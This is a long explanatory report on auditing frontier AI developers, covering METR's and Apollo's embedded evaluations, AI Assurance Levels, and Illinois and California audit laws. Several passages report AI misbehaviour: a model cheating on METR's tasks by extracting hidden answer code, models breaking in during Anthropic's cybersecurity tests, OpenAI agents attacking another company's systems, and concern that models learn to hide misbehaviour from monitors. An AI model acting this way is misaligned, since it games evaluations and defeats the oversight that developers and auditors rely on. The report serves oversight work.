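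METR's external review of the same section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers could criticise the report's reasoning, but had no messages or code to check whether the report was complete. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Later agreements have given some outside assessors much more access.

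The internal reviewer had better evidence but was much less independent. Its review opened with the disclosure that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. Publishing both kinds of review lets readers compare them, and Anthropic also published both for *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

Access doesn't guarantee that insiders will find a problem. According to thezvi, as of the August report, the UK's AI Security Institute was much better than Anthropic's other methods at finding new ways around the company's safeguards. Anthropic learned only after an outside tip that contractors had used a stolen access key to reach Mythos Preview. It discovered the break-ins by its models during cybersecurity tests only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search old records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)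 partly blames those break-ins on poor operational security.

### How commercial pressure can weaken internal checks

A failed check shortly before a launch can cost a developer sales and give a competitor time to catch up. The people who would have to report the failure often own shares in the company, and their managers may control their budgets and promotions. Even if nobody orders a cover-up, these pressures can lead a tester to accept a borderline result or a manager to postpone an awkward review until after the release. Anthropic acknowledges that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and uses public goals partly to counter this.

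Companies can also change a rule rather than break it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a general commitment to pause in the first version of Anthropic's policy. The 2026 version, which an employee checking compliance today would use, lacks that commitment. In May 2026 the company also narrowed its threshold for new biological weapons, from models that "significantly help" an attacker to models that can replace scarce human experts. Three months later, it reported that its models might give significant help but did not meet the new threshold.

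Anthropic said the new wording better reflected the danger it was worried about, which may be true. But a compliance check would find no breach whether or not it is, because the check only tests whether the developer followed the current rule. An internal auditor with a broader mandate could ask who proposed the change, which test results they had already seen, and whether the directors knew that a current model might have crossed the old threshold.

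Developers sometimes act with restraint despite commercial pressure. Eadicicco reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused releases of new advanced models, presumably at a commercial cost. The chief executive can make such a decision without any internal audit, but can also reverse it. Internal auditors need protection that outlasts one executive's good intentions, such as a budget set by the board, pay that does not depend on launches or the share price, and a rule that only the directors can dismiss the chief audit executive.

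## How does an outside audit of an AI developer work?

An outside audit adds a check by people the developer doesn't employ, since even well-protected internal auditors work for the company they examine. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that audits of frontier developers, in the full sense, did not yet exist. But outside evaluators have tried most of the steps, and METR has published enough about its work to show how those steps work in practice.

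### Agreeing the scope and criteria

The auditor and the developer first agree which models, activities and risks the audit will cover. A narrow scope is cheaper but can leave out the riskiest part of the company. Besides its public models, a developer usually has unreleased research models, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions. An auditor who examines only the public chatbot could correctly conclude that it is well protected but miss a more dangerous system that only staff use. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake "portfolio blindness".

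The audit criteria can come from the developer's safety framework, the law or industry practice. If none of these is precise enough, the auditor can investigate specific questions instead. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes several, such as whether a developer's internal AI agents could do serious harm without being caught. An auditor can answer such a question but can't record a nonconformity, because the company hasn't committed to any particular answer.

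### Getting access and gathering evidence

An outside auditor's evidence depends on what the developer agrees to share. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final model, a version without its usual guardrails, the model's written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. For a review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR worked mainly from documents. It read a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions.

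Auditors can find problems by comparing different kinds of evidence. Release logs might show that a model went live on 3 March, while minutes show that the safety committee discussed it on 5 March. The auditors could then interview staff to find out whether the committee had approved the release informally or had not been asked.

### Reaching a conclusion

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much judgement a conclusion can require. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes in half of its attempts. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

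METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted these attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. When it left them out, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based partly on other test scores from OpenAI and on the general trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion seems reasonable, but it gives only limited assurance because some of the evidence came from the company being examined.

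METR also had to interpret misbehaviour that OpenAI had found and reported. It took the reporting as a good sign, since a company that catches overt cheating would probably notice something worse. But it warned that if future models appeared to misbehave less, they might only have learned to hide it, and that outsiders couldn't rule this out without deep access to internal systems.

### The company's response and the published report

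The developer normally sees a draft before publication. Brundage and colleagues think the developer should be able to correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Readers can check whether this rule was followed if the auditor publishes both the draft and the final version. METR (2026) did so in May, when it released its original review of part of Anthropic's February report, an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, and an appendix describing the differences.

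A developer may also want time to fix a weakness before the auditor describes it publicly. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI included such a delay among seven principles for outside assessors. A delay makes sense if attackers could exploit the weakness, but it is harder to justify if the auditor has found that the company skipped a test.

The final report should state the scope, the conclusions, the reasoning and how confident the auditor is. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted version and giving the full text to directors, executives and sometimes regulators.

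The contract determines how freely the auditor can publish its findings. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post. METR's informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change any conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

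### Reviewing compliance with a safety framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) describes how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The paper distinguishes this compliance review from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework is good enough to control the risks. It avoids the word "audit" because that word usually implies a more formal process and higher assurance.

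The company must first choose a reviewer. The options include the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), law firms, consultants, security specialists and AI evaluators such as METR. The company can also hire more than one, such as an accounting firm that knows how to run a review and an evaluator that understands the models.

Homewood and colleagues divide audit evidence into structural, procedural, operational and technical information. If a company promises in its framework that a safety committee will read the test results before every release, an organisation chart (structural) can show that the committee exists. Internal reports (procedural) show how the company has arranged its work. Interviews (operational) can reveal whether members read the results, and the release software (technical) can show whether a launch is possible without their approval.

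Interviews can also uncover problems that nobody has written down. Employees sometimes tell reviewers about failures they haven't mentioned to senior managers, although others may censor themselves.

The reviewer can grade compliance against the text of the framework, which is quick but doesn't clarify vague promises. A second method is to translate the framework into specific controls and check whether the company has implemented each one. A third is to rate how mature each process is. For example, a committee that meets regularly but keeps poor records might score two out of five against a target of three. Maturity ratings reflect partial progress but make it harder to tell whether the company broke a promise.

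Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three packages:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an AI evaluator | Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
| Grading | Against the framework's text | Against a light set of controls | Against a comprehensive set of controls |
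| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| What the company does if it falls short | Delays nothing | Delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delays certain actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist package gives the public almost no assurance. A company could do badly in a review, announce that it had taken place and release its next model on schedule. Many people would assume the company had passed. The review could still help the directors, who would generally see the detailed findings.

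Publishing the result could also help other developers. OpenAI and Anthropic make some of their duties depend on how well competitors protect their own models, which is hard to judge from outside. An independent finding that a rival follows its framework would be better evidence than the rival's own statements.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion with very different amounts of evidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit supports. The levels do not measure how safe a company is, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that the company's safeguards are poor.

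| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, its written reasoning and a little internal information | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the inner workings of key systems, samples of training logs, safety cases, decision records and staff interviews | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
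| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and safety-related messages, with authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing, plus short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Completely new methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on what the company says. Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first audits at this level. Anthropic argued in its risk report that the risk of its models sabotaging people's work was very low but not negligible, and METR examined the argument using redacted and unredacted drafts.

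At AAL-2, the auditor gathers most of the evidence directly. If a developer tested a model's hacking ability five times and reported only the lowest score, an AAL-1 auditor might see only that reassuring score. An AAL-2 auditor could find the other four results in the logs or repeat the test. The AAL-2 auditor would also check that the audited model was the one the public was using.

Neither level is likely to catch a company that is deliberately lying. At AAL-3, auditors look for undisclosed work partly by checking how the company used its computing power. If its chips could have done 100 units of work in three months and its records account for only 85, the auditors have to find out whether the other 15 went unused or went to a secret project.

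AAL-4 is closer to arms control than to ordinary auditing. A safety agreement between the United States and China, for example, might require AAL-4 because each side would worry that the other was cheating.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The most advanced developers could be defined, for example, as companies that in the past year produced a system less than three months behind the best available.

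They estimated in January 2026 that AAL-2 would become practical by the middle of the year, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027. They were unsure of the dates for the two highest levels, and those dates assume significant investment.

The cost estimates for these audits are also very uncertain. An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. The American state laws treat a developer as large if its revenue is above $500 million, and even $5 million would be only 1 per cent of that. Cost therefore seems a smaller obstacle for leading developers than the access they would have to give auditors.

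### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR staff had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic has given six of them company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that the six can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

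Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require narrow redactions. Under the earlier terms for Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic could have blocked their review entirely.

Even a narrow right to redact can let a developer remove much of the evidence from an audit report. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some of the work may have begun before the October announcement, since METR lists a risk assessment exercise that ran from August to October.

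The arrangement reaches AAL-2 in depth of access and has some features of AAL-3. For example, METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, and Brundage and colleagues require auditors to be paid by someone other than the developer only at AAL-3 and above. But AAL-3 also requires a commitment of several years, full access to every model, and an oversight body that receives unredacted reports, and the terms announced in October fall short of that.

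METR's proposals also focus on loss of control, so its work may reveal little about whether a spy could steal the model weights. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but it gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish. The audits therefore provide less assurance about the company as a whole than METR's access suggests.

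### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" there too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations for a pilot programme. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements in more detail.

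| Assessor | Subject | Time and access | Closest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | AAL-2, for one kind of risk |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records | AAL-2, for one training run |
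| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks, with a handful of models, selected tests and safety case documents | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Analysis of model internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | None, since it is closer to consulting |

These projects go deeper than testing a finished model from outside, but each covers only a small part of the company. Even together, they would not show whether OpenAI follows its Preparedness Framework. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz seems right that the programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord but falls short of Altman's pledge.

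The main criticism is that assessors have limited contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. If someone not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This restriction could matter a great deal, because Anthropic's model found omissions in the August Risk Report partly by reading staff messages.

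OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees. They can also ask the company for an attestation, a formal statement confirming something they have learned informally.

The attestation rule keeps an employee's casual or mistaken remark from being published as a finding. But it also means that if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system often fails, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

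Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it has access to at least one. Some of the most serious risks may therefore appear in the unredacted report but not in the public one. OpenAI also decides whether to grant Transluce more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

Under these terms, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. This helps oversight inside OpenAI because the committee will have evidence about the company's testing that did not come from the executives it oversees.

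### Secrecy and security

Developers have good reasons to limit what auditors see. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data.

Attackers also target AI evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and that in May they probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but considered both incidents near misses.

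A developer can supervise auditors in a secure environment or divide the work so that no single auditor sees everything. Audits can also use secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer where an auditor can test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. According to Brundage and colleagues, the nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

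These measures protect secrets during the audit but do not help the public check the result. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible.

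METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible. But Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the rate of progress, and readers could not tell how close the indicator was to that level.

Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's November study to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious safety concern as well as a commercial one. METR addressed the redactions as far as it could by listing which important evidence it was able to discuss and which it wasn't. Readers can see from the list where they have to trust METR, but not whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly.

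In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that this kind of trust is premature because researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. METR's study supports her argument, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. Her objection is less persuasive for simple compliance questions, such as whether a committee met before a release, which an auditor can reliably answer without publishing the minutes.

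For the harder questions, a regulator or a second group of experts could read the unredacted evidence and publish a view on whether it supports the auditor's conclusion. This would expose an auditor's mistakes without giving the evidence to competitors, though it would not satisfy Cotra's demand for openness.

If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do when a company withholds records. Otherwise, a company could get a better report by hiding its weakest area. In practice, the auditor could report that it has no basis for confidence in a safeguard it was not allowed to examine.

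### Models that change faster than audits

An outside audit can take longer than the usual interval between major model releases. METR's review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August Risk Report assessed the models the company had on 15 July. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after that date, which is slightly longer than the usual interval. Four days later, Anthropic gave its verdict on a newer model, Mythos 5.2. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are also longer than the usual interval, so a new model could well appear before Apollo finishes.

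An annual audit, such as Illinois will require, works well for checking whether a company kept its promises over the past year, but its findings about the safety of a current model soon go out of date. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happen. Automated monitoring would cover whatever changes fastest. Each conclusion would state the conditions under which it holds, for example that the model can't run code or that a particular filter is active, and would lapse if those conditions changed.

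Continuous monitoring could have shown immediately that Anthropic's biological weapons filters were not running on its contractors' platforms, whereas an annual audit might not have taken place until months later. But such extensive monitoring is part of AAL-3, which is not yet practical, and it would give outsiders a permanent connection to the systems that developers most want to protect.

Auditors can also start before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such testing would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company's systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Outside evaluators who work inside the company can examine versions of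 a model during training, when staff may already be using them.

A review before each launch would keep the evidence recent but give the company a reason to hurry the auditor. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR instead tried a fixed period, from 16 February to 16 March, during which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. If METR repeated this for one month each quarter, no launch would depend on the result, but a model that appeared just after one assessment could go unexamined for about two months.

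## Who may audit a developer, and what makes an auditor independent?

METR, Apollo and the other outside evaluators examine developers by agreement, so a developer can choose its examiner or refuse to have one. From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will prevent the largest developers from refusing. The bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require outside audits of AI developers.

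### What the Illinois audit covers

The Act's audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. For example, a company that already trained frontier models and whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029 and need an auditor from 1 April.

Each year the company must hire a third party to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the Act. Section 10 requires the company to follow a published safety framework, publish transparency reports, send summaries of its internal risk assessments to the state and avoid misleading statements. The audit does not cover the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is in another section. An auditor could therefore give a good report to a developer that had reported an incident a month late, unless the developer's own framework promised to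 meet the deadline. The law firm Cooley describes the audit as covering the whole Act, but the text published by the Illinois General Assembly limits it to Section 10.

The audit is mainly what Homewood and colleagues call a compliance review, rather than a judgement of whether the framework is good enough. But the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority.

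The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it publishes under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. These restrictions protect secrets, but they could leave the auditor unable to show later what a conclusion was based on.

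The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviation, and suggest remedies. It must also describe the audit's methods and the kinds of information reviewed, name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. Officials can also request the report, but the audit clause entitles them only to a redacted copy. Another section exempts unredacted audit reports in officials' possession from freedom of information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some.

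The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit and does not specify the period it must cover. The duty to have a framework begins on the same day as the audit duty, so an auditor who started in January 2028 would have few records to check. The first informative reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

A developer that has no audit faces a fine. An unfavorable audit is not itself a violation, but if the auditor finds that the developer broke its own framework, the attorney general can sue over the breach. Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises companies to review how legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential, applies to audits. Developers therefore have a financial reason to prefer an auditor who writes mild reports.

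### Laws that regulate the auditors

Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", but they do not need approval in advance. California does not require audits of frontier developers but has begun to regulate auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on this subject on 9 September 2026, CIO Dive reported.

| Measure | Status | Effect | Main date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Requires an annual audit of large frontier developers | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
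| California SB 813 | Law | Creates a voluntary scheme for designating expert auditors | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Law | Creates a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones from certain audits | Ban from 1 January 2029 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law | Orders a study of a framework for such auditors and possibly of licensing | Report due by 1 November 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill | Would require independent audits | None |

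SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), concerns "independent verification organizations", auditors that California has designated as experts in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors apply for this status, what criteria they must meet and when they can lose it. The agency must consider their technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. A developer can pay a designated auditor at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

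The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know which tests are realistic, and each company has an interest in strict audits of its rivals. But the companies also share an interest in cheap and lenient audits, so the agency will need the other members to resist weak criteria.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. No company has to use a designated organisation, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the scheme voluntary. Under an early version, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a designated organisation had certified its model, unless an injured person proved otherwise. Legislators dropped this presumption, which would have given developers a much stronger incentive to seek certification, but also a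 reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case.

Under the final text of *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), auditors must register from 2029 before they can offer, sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. This probably includes audits of whether a developer follows its safety framework, as SB 53 requires it to.

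To register, an auditor must list its certifications, the laws it audits against and the standards it uses. It does not have to pass an examination, and the state must announce that registration is not an endorsement. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem. Registered auditors must keep the evidence for their conclusions for at least ten years. An auditor using one audit for both states would have to reconcile this duty with any ban on copying that the developer imposed under Illinois law.

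Virginia has not yet created any rules for auditors. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026) records that the governor approved HB 797 on 8 April 2026 and that it took effect on 1 July. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), the commission must study whether a framework for verification organisations is feasible, and must study licensing only if it recommends such a framework. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, describes the act as an order to recommend licensing laws, which goes further than the act's text.

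HB 797 names the Virginia Information Technologies Agency as a possible licensing body. But Mirshahi (2026) reports in *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns* that a state watchdog found Virginia has unclear rules on AI and no guidance on assessing its risks. An agency that struggles to oversee AI in state government may not be ready to judge who is competent to audit Anthropic or Google.

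### Federal proposals

Members of Congress have proposed national audits, but no such bill has become law. In June 2026 the Great American AI Act proposed twice-yearly audits of leading developers, along with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

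A narrower bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act, followed on 23 July, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). It would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Its lead sponsor is the Republican Jay Obernolte, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet* reports that a revised version would not override stronger state laws.

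OpenAI endorsed the plan for third-party reviews in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. 金融界's *OpenAI支持美众议院两党AI安全提案关键条款* (2026) describes narrower support, for the provision that would let independent verification organisations into the companies. Days earlier, OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory rules that included independent assessment and tests before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). OpenAI also has a commercial reason to support such a law, since it has already hired outside assessors and a national requirement would make its competitors do the same.

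*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. If Congress requires audits, Illinois could let developers follow the federal rules instead of its own, but only if the federal audits were at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's.

### Five conditions of independence

An auditor that owns no shares in a developer may still get most of its income from that developer. To judge an auditor's independence, it helps to ask separately who pays it, who chooses it, who can dismiss it, who can change its report, and whether it also advises the developer.

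| Condition | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The developer, but not according to the result | The developer can pay reasonable compensation | Terms undefined |
| Who chooses | The developer | No rule, so normally the developer | The developer |
| Who can dismiss | No limit on dismissal by the developer | No limit on dismissal by the developer | Undefined |
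| Advice to the developer | No explicit ban, but neither side can have a financial interest in the other | The auditor cannot audit its own work | Undefined |
| Changes to the report | The developer can redact the published copy but must justify this | No rule on editing, but the auditor must disclose gaps in its evidence | Undefined |

The Illinois rule on payment prevents a bonus for a favourable report, but the auditor may still hope to be hired again. If an auditor charges $1 million a year and expects to do five annual audits, a harsh first report puts $4 million of future fees at risk, even though no payment formally depends on the result.

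A developer that dislikes a draft audit report might also end the contract and find another auditor. Illinois requires developers to publish the reports they receive, so if a developer dismissed its auditor before receiving a report, the public might never learn of the dispute. Legislators could prevent this by requiring developers to announce every dismissal and to let the auditor publish its account of the reasons.

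The rules on advice address the conflict of interest Arthur Andersen had as both Enron's auditor and its consultant. California's rule would stop a firm from auditing controls it had helped design. It would not clearly stop the firm from selling the developer unrelated advice, unless the fees were large enough to impair the firm's objectivity.

In Illinois, whether an auditor is independent depends on the meaning of "financial interest", which the Act does not define. A court could decide that a large consulting contract counts, or that only holdings such as shares do. The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which may include accountants' stricter rules on independence.

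Illinois does not regulate who can comment on drafts, so the developer's influence over the report before the auditor signs depends on the contract. California requires auditors to state which matters within the scope they did not assess and what evidence they lacked. This is a useful protection against a developer that withholds records, but AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the company, not to publish it.

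### The accord's external auditor

The White House accord sets a deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring external auditors. Illinois's audit duty begins a year later, and California's ban on unregistered auditors takes effect a year after that.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who can conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A signatory could therefore claim to have kept its promise after hiring the firm that designed its safety controls, limiting the audit to one product, keeping the right to end the contract at any time and having its lawyers approve the report. Another could make the same claim after hiring an unpaid nonprofit that has broad access and doesn't need approval for its conclusions.

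Desai has a financial interest in this argument because her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits, as her article discloses. Schellman also issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Her criticism of the accord is still sound, because the missing definitions leave room for very different audits. Her proposals for minimum assessor qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation deserve more caution. They could improve audits, but they could also favour established firms like hers over nonprofits such as METR, which have more experience of testing frontier models.

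Signatories could strengthen the accord without a new law by letting the independent board committee it calls for, rather than executives, choose the auditor, set its fee and decide whether to dismiss it. The committee's members would still work for the company's benefit, but they would have less reason than executives to protect a particular launch.

### Too few people with both skills

Desai argues that judging a frontier developer's whole system takes expertise in both auditing and AI. An accountant might confirm that a committee read a test report without noticing that the test was too easy. A machine learning researcher might find a flaw in the test but fail to check whether the committee ever met.

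SB 315 requires the auditor to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could bring in specialists from an AI evaluator. California likewise requires a registered auditor's team to have the necessary skills collectively, though licensed accountants can satisfy this rule by following their profession's standards. In a mixed team, the person who signs the report may be unable to judge its most important technical finding, so the report should identify who reached each conclusion.

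METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo has six at OpenAI. Each team focuses on a limited set of risks. If each of the accord's six signatories needed a six-person team for each of four areas, such as misuse, loss of control, security and governance, they would need 144 people in total. That is a small number for a large accounting firm, but few people have audited frontier developers because the work is new.

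Rules on independence make the shortage worse. Many of the people who understand frontier models best have probably worked for a developer. Under AB 1405, an auditor cannot assign someone to audit a company if, in the previous 12 months, that person had material responsibility there for the subject of the audit. An engineer who left Google's safety team in March 2029 could audit OpenAI immediately, but would have to wait until March 2030 to audit that team's work.

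Earlier versions of the bill also banned auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only bans them from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job during the audit. The narrower ban makes auditing a more attractive career for specialists, but it also gives auditors who hope to work for the developer soon afterwards a reason to be lenient.

The cost of registration could also keep small evaluators out. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate that the scheme in an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. The final law allows fees up to the reasonable cost of administration. If fees had to raise $5 million a year and only 50 auditors registered, they would pay an average of $100,000 each. The average would be lower if many firms that audit other kinds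 of AI also registered.

### Which remedies would help most?

The Transparency Coalition argues that audit firms stake their reputations on the accounts they approve, and cites Arthur Andersen's collapse after Enron. But the risk to its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving Enron's accounts. Fear of ruin is also a weak safeguard if the harm is a biological attack, because the auditor would collapse only after the attack had happened.

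After Enron, Congress changed auditors' incentives through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act banned auditors of listed companies from selling those clients many kinds of consulting, and made a committee of each company's independent directors responsible for hiring and overseeing the auditor. It also required the lead audit partner to change every five years and created a public board to inspect audit firms, but audited companies still paid their auditors.

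A ban on consulting seems the easiest of these rules to copy, because it needs no new institution. If a developer pays a firm $1 million a year for an audit and $5 million for advice, the firm risks losing $6 million a year by writing a harsh report. The ban would reduce that to $1 million. The disadvantage is that a developer with few experts to choose from would have to decide whether to use each one as an adviser or an auditor.

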